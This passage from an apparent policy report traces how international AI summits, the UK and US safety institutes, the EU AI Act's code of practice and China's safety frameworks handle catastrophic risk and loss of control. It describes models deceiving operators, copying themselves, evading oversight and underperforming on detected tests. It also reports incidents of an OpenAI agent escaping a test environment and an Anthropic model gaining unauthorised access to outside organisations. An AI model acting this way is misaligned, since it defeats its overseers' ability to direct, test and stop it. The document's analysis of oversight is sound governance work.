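The phrase about control frames the problem as an accident, and it is a mild way to describe people permanently losing control of AI. The declaration does not mention extinction. But the signatories, who included the United States and China, put catastrophe in the main text and called work on understanding it "especially urgent". The ministers who adopted the OECD's principles had left catastrophe out of their main text.

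The countries resolved to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI and "as appropriate act", but took on no firm duty. They encouraged developers to be open about how they would handle dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) records that they also agreed to a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and it became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition still covers loss of control. The report was to summarise research without recommending policy.

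In May 2024, leaders and ministers at the Seoul summit signed separate texts, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals", but did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement with a section on each goal.

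The word "catastrophic" appears in neither text. The ministers wrote of "severe risks", but they described the danger more specifically than the Bletchley declaration had. A keyword search would miss this and suggest that they had diluted the declaration. One severe risk was a model that helps people outside governments to make or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. Including propensity was an advance, because the fear about loss of control is largely about what systems tend to do, and a system may be able to deceive its operators without tending to do so.

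The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

An invented example shows what such a threshold would measure. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The world can expect about one successful attack in 1,000 years. A model that raises each person's chance to 1 in 10,000 would raise the rate to one attack in ten years. If the developer's safeguards turn away 99% of these people, leaving them with their original chance, the rate falls to about one in 500 years. The ministers wanted to judge a model by its danger without safeguards, which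 here is one attack every ten years. Officials could then see how much depends on the safeguards and what would happen if somebody broke them.

The main gap in NIST's framework was the lack of a common limit, which shared thresholds could have provided. The ministers proposed no penalty for crossing a threshold, but shared thresholds would at least have made it possible to see which companies were exceeding them.

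Of the countries that had signed at Bletchley, only China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign the ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley, also signed it.

### Paris and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. The closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains no thresholds and no promise to keep working on them. It also doesn't mention catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promised in that passage to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the danger that AI will spread falsehoods.

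Most of the text is about other subjects. The signatories wanted to narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries, prevent a few companies from dominating the market, and prepare workers for AI. They set up a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study the effects on jobs. They also discussed AI's energy use for the first time at these summits. They still wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the text no longer covered the danger that had brought governments to Bletchley.

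Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union's commission. The United States and Britain refused. The statement contained nothing about catastrophic risk, so that cannot have been their objection.

Critics of the safety agenda welcomed this change of direction. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) gives several reasons for it. One is the Trump administration, which had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. Vice President JD Vance complained there of "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that restrictions would paralyse a promising technology. But France had begun to plan the summit well before Trump's election, so Kraus also looks at French industry. France had proposed rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy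 in opposing them. Between those dates, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million to develop such models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company. The timing suggests that Mistral may have shaped the summit, but it is not direct evidence.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces the closing text, which has seven themes, including skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and wider access to computing resources. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the text, and "voluntary" appears ten times. In the section on secure and trusted AI, the participants called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust and economic benefit. They added that it "remains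 important" to understand "potential security aspects", but did not name any.

The declaration's list of endorsers has 89 entries: 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund (IFAD). The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a summary backed by the Indian government, gives a total of 91 endorsers.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
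|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | Deception, self-copying and other ways to evade oversight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Next step on these dangers | Shared evidence, national policies, further summits | Proposals for risk thresholds before Paris | None | None |
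| Prominent new themes | | Innovation and inclusivity as equal goals | Energy, jobs, market concentration | Skills, AI for science, access to computing |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and IFAD |
| US, UK and China | All three | US and UK | China | All three |

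The growing number of signatories explains only part of why the summit texts became emptier. A text that nearly 90 governments can accept is likely to be vague, but the G7 made a similar shift with the same seven members. In 2023 they asked developers, in a code of conduct, to test whether models could copy themselves. In 2025 their leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, as Kraus points out, does not contain the word "safety". Rivalry between the United States and China does not explain the change, since both had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

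The later summits were not failures on their own terms. A government whose people have little access to computers or electricity has good reason to want a summit about access. But the hosts could have added subjects like this and still kept a paragraph on severe risks, as the ministers in Seoul did.

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". These would fit a text like New Delhi's or one like Bletchley's, and the Swiss government has deliberately left room for the plan to change. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that in October 2026 members of the Swiss parliament from every party group called for global AI risks to be at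 the centre of the summit.

Catastrophic harm has meanwhile returned as a topic in one international forum, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026. The participants in Paris had reaffirmed the plan to hold it. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a report from the UN's news service, described the meeting's main question as whether AI could benefit everyone safely, fairly and without catastrophic harm.

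### The British institute

Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million in early 2023. It soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, in November, the AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* remarked on the "bevy of names" but described the same purpose behind all of them.

In a paper to Parliament, the government said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The paper also reported some experts' concern that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". In the foreword, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." In 1965, Good had introduced the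 idea of an intelligence explosion, which White House officials set aside in 2016.

The institute was to test models in four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities** are abilities that could help someone do harm, for example in cybercrime, biology, chemistry or large disinformation campaigns.
- **Societal impacts** include biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological effects and damage to trust in institutions.
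- **System safety and security** concerns the precautions around a model, such as how easily a determined person can break its safeguards.
- **Loss of control** covers the ability to deceive human operators, to copy itself and to adapt when people try to intervene. The institute might also track how far AI systems can help to create more powerful ones.

The government said the loss-of-control tests were meant to avoid "accidents", by which it meant people losing the ability to restrain a system. Testing whether a model adapts to human intervention also covers what the European assessment list left out when it asked about a stop button.

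The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's mandate as covering risks from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity losing control of AI completely. The mandate was therefore as broad as a typical trustworthy AI framework, with loss of control added.

The AI Safety Institute was not a regulator and had few formal powers. It depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and a company could release a model even after an alarming test result. The institute would not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. It did have expertise, and in a progress report after almost eight months of work, it said it had 23 technical researchers, aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing advanced models before their release.

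### The American institute and the complaint of March 2024

The Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it within NIST. Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million for the institute in the 2024 budget, less than a tenth of what Britain had announced for its taskforce.

In March, Albergotti (2024) complained in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the institute's mandate ran from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, compared this to asking the workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. No single organisation would have the staff to do all of that. Albergotti also thought the people trying to prevent a nuclear disaster would suffer if the public associated them with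 arguments about the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures.

Two prominent figures in the debate on catastrophic risk also wanted narrower terms. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, advised people to name their particular concern, such as deepfakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair were different projects and needed different names. He also guessed that bias researchers were broadening the term on purpose, "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". He offered no evidence of such a plan, and a term can be diluted without anyone intending it.

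The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti nearly the opposite history. She said that academics and teams at technology companies had long used "safety" in a broad sense, and that newcomers such as Britain's institute wanted to restrict it to technical problems with future systems. Nelson was right that engineers and companies had used the word broadly, but she overstated the contrast with Britain's institute, whose mandate also included bias, privacy and psychological harm. The two governments differed mainly in emphasis and funding.

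Albergotti's practical argument depends on how much of a testing office's staff and equipment can be shared across subjects. A team that can run a model through thousands of prompts can look for biased answers as well as dangerous ones, but a biologist who can judge instructions for growing a virus is of little help in a study of hiring software. With $10 million, an institute that hired for every subject in its mandate would have had very few people for each.

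The political warning proved more accurate than the organisational one. Kraus reports that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he called censorship during the Biden years. By then, having "safety" in its name put an institute in an awkward position in Washington, regardless of what it tested.

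### The renamings of 2025

Britain acted first. On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

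The government also insisted that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would continue as before, and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said the new name better fit priorities the team had "always" had. This does not fit the founding mandate, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in one of its four areas, though it may fairly describe how researchers spent their time. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. He feared that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle would now go unaddressed.

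The announcement also left out loss of control. It listed only dangers from people misusing AI, so the new name could have meant the end of work on systems that act against their makers. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) addressed both omissions in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee. The science department would remain responsible for bias, which it would address through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and through its work on checking AI products. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle also wrote that future risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country should not ignore them.

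The institute's later research supports this. Three of the seven example research areas on the AI Security Institute's website concern loss of control. Alignment is the study of whether systems behave as people intend. Control is the study of how to oversee a system safely even if it is somewhat misaligned. Autonomy covers a model's ability to do AI research, copy itself, manipulate people and evade attempts to restrain it.

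| Area in the 2023 mandate | After February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Kept, with a new team on criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts | Bias dropped. Work continues on how AI influences people and on making society more resilient |
| System safety and security | Kept, as research on safeguards |
| Loss of control | Kept, as research on alignment, control and autonomy |

"Security" suited this work better than "safety" in one respect, because security specialists expect an intelligent opponent. Andrew Critch had recommended that attitude to the White House in 2016. A ministry that speaks of security can discuss a misaligned system in the same terms, although it may be tempted to look for the opponent only among criminals and foreign states.

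The American institute changed more abruptly. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners new instructions, which removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The administration had therefore replaced one worry about bias, that AI discriminates against minorities, with another, that AI has left-wing opinions.

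In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of its new tasks was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", as Kraus notes. This trade policy gives a testing body a reason to play down evidence that other countries might use to justify regulation. But the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, also told the centre to evaluate national security risks. It listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. The best sign that the administration had not dropped loss of control is the AI Action Plan, published a month later, which prioritised research on controlling AI systems.

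The institutes set aside the broad agenda but kept much of the catastrophic content, more securely in London than in Washington. This reversed the pattern in the White House research plans and IEEE's guide, which kept the broad agenda while reducing or dropping catastrophic content. One likely reason is that defence ministries and intelligence agencies already worry about weapons and cyberattacks, so a government that wanted to cut "safety" could keep these subjects under "security" without appearing to contradict itself.

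### What the institutes can and cannot test

Misuse is the easier danger to test. Specialists can ask a model for help with a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure, judge the answers, and repeat the test with each new model. The AI Security Institute has used such results to compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models. In 2026 the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

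This limits what safeguards can do. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, its developer can make it refuse harmful requests and watch for abuse. Once an open model has the same ability, users can remove its refusals and run it on their own computers. In the invented example about biological weapons, attacks would then go from one in 500 years back towards one in ten years. A government that learns of a dangerous cyber ability when a closed model is released may have less than six months to prepare before open models have it too.

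Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model must have both the ability and the tendency to cause it. If a model cannot copy itself or deceive its operators, testers don't need to know whether it would. Once it can, they have to find out how it behaves when it believes the opportunity is real. They then face the problem of the agent that collected keys, and must also allow for models that recognise a test. The British institute conceded in its founding paper that evaluations may not reveal the limits of a model's abilities or prove that safeguards work.

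Three years of research have not removed that doubt. In November 2026 the institute's directors warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

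The next day Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self 2026, *Burnham*). Burnham wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and hopes for a G20 deal in 2027.

Neither institute has a ready test for structural risk, because examining a single model will not show how states and companies respond to one another. Nor will it show how dependent society is becoming on AI. The British institute's resilience work may help with dependence, but it is much less developed as a form of testing than work on cyberattacks or weapons.

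British spending reflects the same order of priorities. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, more than the taskforce's original funding. It also set aside £165 million to detect and counter biological threats, including £100 million for a new laboratory. It promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs.

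The AI Security Institute has gained influence as well as money, which is relevant to the view that broad agendas give concern about catastrophe a place in government. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government's website now lists the institute under the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, rather than under the science department. The institute still has no power to stop the release of an AI model.

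### Early access to American models

The US government used such a power in 2026, but under export law. In June President Trump issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

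The order is a much stronger intervention than anything in the summit texts or NIST's framework, because it forced Anthropic to take its models off the market. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an obvious candidate to do the testing, since it belongs to the department that gave the order and is responsible for evaluating models for national security risks.

Thirty days is enough time to repeat established tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help with weapons, but probably too short to investigate seriously whether a new model has acquired goals of its own. Researchers do not yet know how to settle that question even with more time.

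In Seoul, ministers had wanted to work out with companies and researchers when a risk becomes severe. The American framework may contain such a limit, but *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), from the news site The Information, reported in November that officials would not disclose details. The public therefore cannot tell whether the risk of loss of control would delay a release, or how bad a test result would have to be to delay one.

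## Rules that put loss of control back: the EU AI Act and China's safety framework

When governments left loss of control out of the Paris summit's closing text in February 2025, the European Union already had a law requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. Seven months later, a Chinese standards committee listed human control first among principles for trustworthy AI. Both frameworks grew out of the trustworthy AI agenda. Breaking the European rules can lead to fines, while the Chinese framework is only guidance.

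### From products to models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which were either safety parts of regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, or systems for sensitive decisions, such as hiring and lending. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which later amended the Act, lists the problems that the high-risk rules address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. This list is close to the list of qualities in the 2019 guidelines and does not include loss of control.

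A general-purpose model fitted badly into this scheme because it has no single intended use. National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed, and they agreed on a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released it. They mostly treated a general-purpose system as a component that somebody else might build into a high-risk product. They were concerned with who in the supply chain should answer for a faulty hiring tool.

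In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for duties on developers of "foundation models", regardless of how customers used the models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models that autumn. The December 2023 compromise requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act entered into force in August 2024.

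The Act's definition of systemic risk covers catastrophes but does not mention them. It applies to risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

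Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, gives the details. It mentions chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley declaration. A recital imposes no duty, but it guides how officials and courts read the articles.

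### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Engineers often estimate this figure as

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 10 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

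A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But compute indicates danger only indirectly, and a developer who finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk.

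The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules described below assumed the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add measures of capability, so that the duties would continue to apply only to the most advanced models.

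These duties are to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft. The Act states them briefly and in general terms, so it provides for a code of practice that explains how to fulfil them.

### What a signatory must do about loss of control

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. One stated aim of the chapter is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, which is also an aim of the Act. The chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

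The code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources include misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changed goals, power-seeking, and AI that builds other AI. The definition is in an appendix, but one of the code's main measures obliges signatories to work through that appendix.

Under NIST's framework, a company could miss this danger if nobody put it on the list. Under the code, it has to do the following:

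1. **Describe scenarios** in which people lose control of the model.
2. **Test the model** with the best available methods, looking at its tendencies as well as its abilities. The code counts it as deception if a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.
3. **Set risk tiers** that it can measure, including at least one that the model has not reached.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable**, with a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail.
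5. **Stop or restrict the model** if the risk is unacceptable. This applies to development and use as well as to sale.
6. **Report to the AI Office**, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, with a detailed justification for going ahead.

The company must also give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the model's written reasoning. If the model copies its own weights out of secure storage, the company must report the breach within five days of learning that the model was involved. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

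The code lets each company choose its own risk tolerance, as NIST's framework does. But a company that accepts a high risk has to explain to the AI Office why that risk is acceptable, and the Commission can order changes or take the model off the market. The code doesn't require approval before release. A company submits its report by the time it releases the model, and the AI Office may let it submit the full version up to 15 working days later.

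Companies must define their tiers by what a model can do, and may also include what it tends to do. This is cautious, because a model that can evade oversight reaches the tier even if it has never tried to. But once every leading model can evade oversight, companies face the same difficulty as the testing institutes in judging what a model tends to do.

The older concerns remain but carry less weight than in the 2019 guidelines, which made fairness a requirement and mentioned general AI in a footnote. Discrimination and privacy are now in a longer list of examples that signatories draw on when looking for further systemic risks. The tendencies that signatories should consider include "discriminatory bias" and unreliable performance as well as power-seeking. A company has to analyse loss of control in every case, but it has to analyse bias only if it concludes that the model's bias amounts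 to a systemic risk.

### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced that about 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic and Mistral also signed, Mistral despite its co-founder's warnings about the Act.

Meta complained that Europe was on the wrong path and refused to sign the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risk, and criticised the parts on transparency and copyright for "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company signed.

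Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds everyone who sells such a model in the EU. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, but the code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

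### The first enforcement

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Such a fine can change the earlier calculation, in which a $200 million safeguard would save a company's owners at most $50 million in expected losses. If the company has annual sales of $20 billion, the largest fine is $600 million. The safeguard costs the owners $150 million more than it saves them, so it becomes worth buying if they think the chance of the full fine is above 25% ($150 million divided by $600 million). The fine therefore works only if the regulator is likely enough to notice that the safeguard is missing.

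Enforcing the EU AI Act depends on staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before enforcement began. The chairs of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They also complained that nobody there was assigned to follow new developments in AI, and said Britain's AI Security Institute was better at recruiting, although it has no regulation to enforce.

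The first test came almost at once, in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. In a second case that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

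The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations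 that month.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these events. The OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law applies to such escapes. The Act's article on scope refers to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models. On a narrow reading, a developer has no duties for a model it is still testing. However, the code describes risk management as covering development before a model's release, and a company that tests a new model usually has others on sale. The question matters more for loss of control than for misuse, because criminals generally need access to a model before they can misuse it, while a model may first evade its developers in the laboratory.

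Even if the Act applies, officials rely heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three nonprofits and several researchers asked for the capacity to check what companies say about computing power and test results.

### What the simplification package changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify several digital laws. Legislators fast-tracked the part on AI so that it would take effect before the high-risk rules did, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They signed it on 8 July 2026.

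| Part of the Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | Rules apply from August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Models with systemic risk | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Same dates |
| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Systems whose developer also made the underlying model | Also covers companies in the same group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines |
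| Codes of practice for general-purpose models | The Commission could give a code general validity across the EU | It no longer can |
| Banned practices | | Two added, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material |

The package postponed the part of the Act that came from the trustworthy AI agenda and left the part on systemic risk on schedule. Legislators gave practical reasons for the delay, mainly that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They had not decided that bias matters less than catastrophe. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point for market surveillance. The systemic-risk rules did not depend on national authorities because one office in Brussels enforces them.

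The change to the codes slightly weakens the rules on loss of control. Legislators described the codes as having "limited legal effect", and the Commission can no longer turn this code into something closer to binding rules. If Meta continues to refuse to sign the code, it will still have the general duties in the Act.

### China's two frameworks

TC260, a Chinese national standards committee on cybersecurity, published *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. The framework was meant to put into practice the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles the Chinese government had announced in October 2023. It divides risks into those inherent in AI, such as bias, weak robustness and poor explainability, and those that arise from its use.

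This first version already covered catastrophic risk. The last ethical risk it listed was that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. It also warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction. The second version, of September 2025, moved and expanded this coverage of catastrophic risk.

| | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 |
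|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One future danger at the end of the ethical risks | Part of a new governing principle, and the subject of the first principle for trustworthy AI |
| Weapons | AI lowers the barrier for non-experts | Also explains how AI systems could retrieve dangerous knowledge, and advises keeping it out of training data |
| Safety guidelines | Grouped by type of developer, provider or user | Cover each stage from development to use |
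| Legal force | Guidance | Guidance |

The new governing principle in China's safety framework combines trustworthy use of AI with preventing loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reports that an appendix called "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI" begins with the need for a system of human control at critical points.

In version 2.0, the committee also uses "loss of control" in a second sense. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This means people losing control of information to the benefit of terrorists, which is misuse, so counting the phrase would overstate how much the committee wrote about AI escaping human direction.

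Neither version has penalties. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of the standards committee. Such documents can influence later standards, but the most relevant national standard, which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, predates version 2.0. According to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the authorities issued the standard in April 2025, five months before version 2.0, and it took effect that November. It therefore cannot have been written to carry out the new principle. It is also a recommended standard, as the "T" in GB/T 45654 indicates.

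*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) contrasts the Chinese framework and the European code, which list specific risks, with NIST's framework, which describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system. Either kind of list can just as easily omit loss of control, but when a list of risks includes it, a reader can see whether a company has dealt with it. Words like "safe" and "reliable" leave the company to decide which dangers count.

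### Why the content came back

More capable AI, the most obvious explanation for the return of loss of control, made general-purpose AI hard for legislators to ignore but did not determine which of its risks they wrote down. The timing fits in Europe, where the Parliament asked for duties on the models themselves half a year after ChatGPT appeared. China's second framework was meant to take account of the latest developments in the technology. But models also improved greatly between the Bletchley and Paris summits, and governments responded by saying less about catastrophe.

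Advocates had more influence on that choice, at least in Europe. The Future of Life Institute urged the EU in 2021 to bring general-purpose AI into the Act, and several people who worked on catastrophic risk then helped write the code. Yoshua Bengio led one of its working groups while chairing the *International AI Safety Report*, and Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair, was a lead writer of that report. Another vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had only been able to comment on NIST's framework. These drafters still worked under a law that others had passed, and they revised the text over several rounds of comments from companies and civil society.

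That law came out of the trustworthy AI agenda. The expert group behind the 2019 guidelines had also called for binding rules, and by the time ChatGPT appeared, the Commission's proposal was more than 18 months old and still open to amendment. Legislators could therefore add a chapter on general-purpose models without starting a new law. The wording of recital 110 suggests that they also drew on the Bletchley summit. Later summits dropped Bletchley's language on control, but the EU had already copied it into legislation. The code's drafters cited that recital when they chose their four risks.

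The evidence on China is thinner, because the committee's internal discussions are not public. In a commentary on the website of China's internet regulator, quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the second version a "major leap" and linked it to humanity's long-term survival. The regulator was therefore willing to publish such views, but Wang was writing about a finished document and may have had no part in the change. The 2023 initiative is better evidence, because in it the government had already asked developers to keep AI under human control and, in the same passage, to build trustworthy AI. The committee could therefore expand on loss of control by developing an existing government position.

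## The charge of safety-washing

Most of the documents before the European code and China's second framework called only for safe, robust and reliable AI. Critics say this wording lets organisations get credit for work they would have done anyway.

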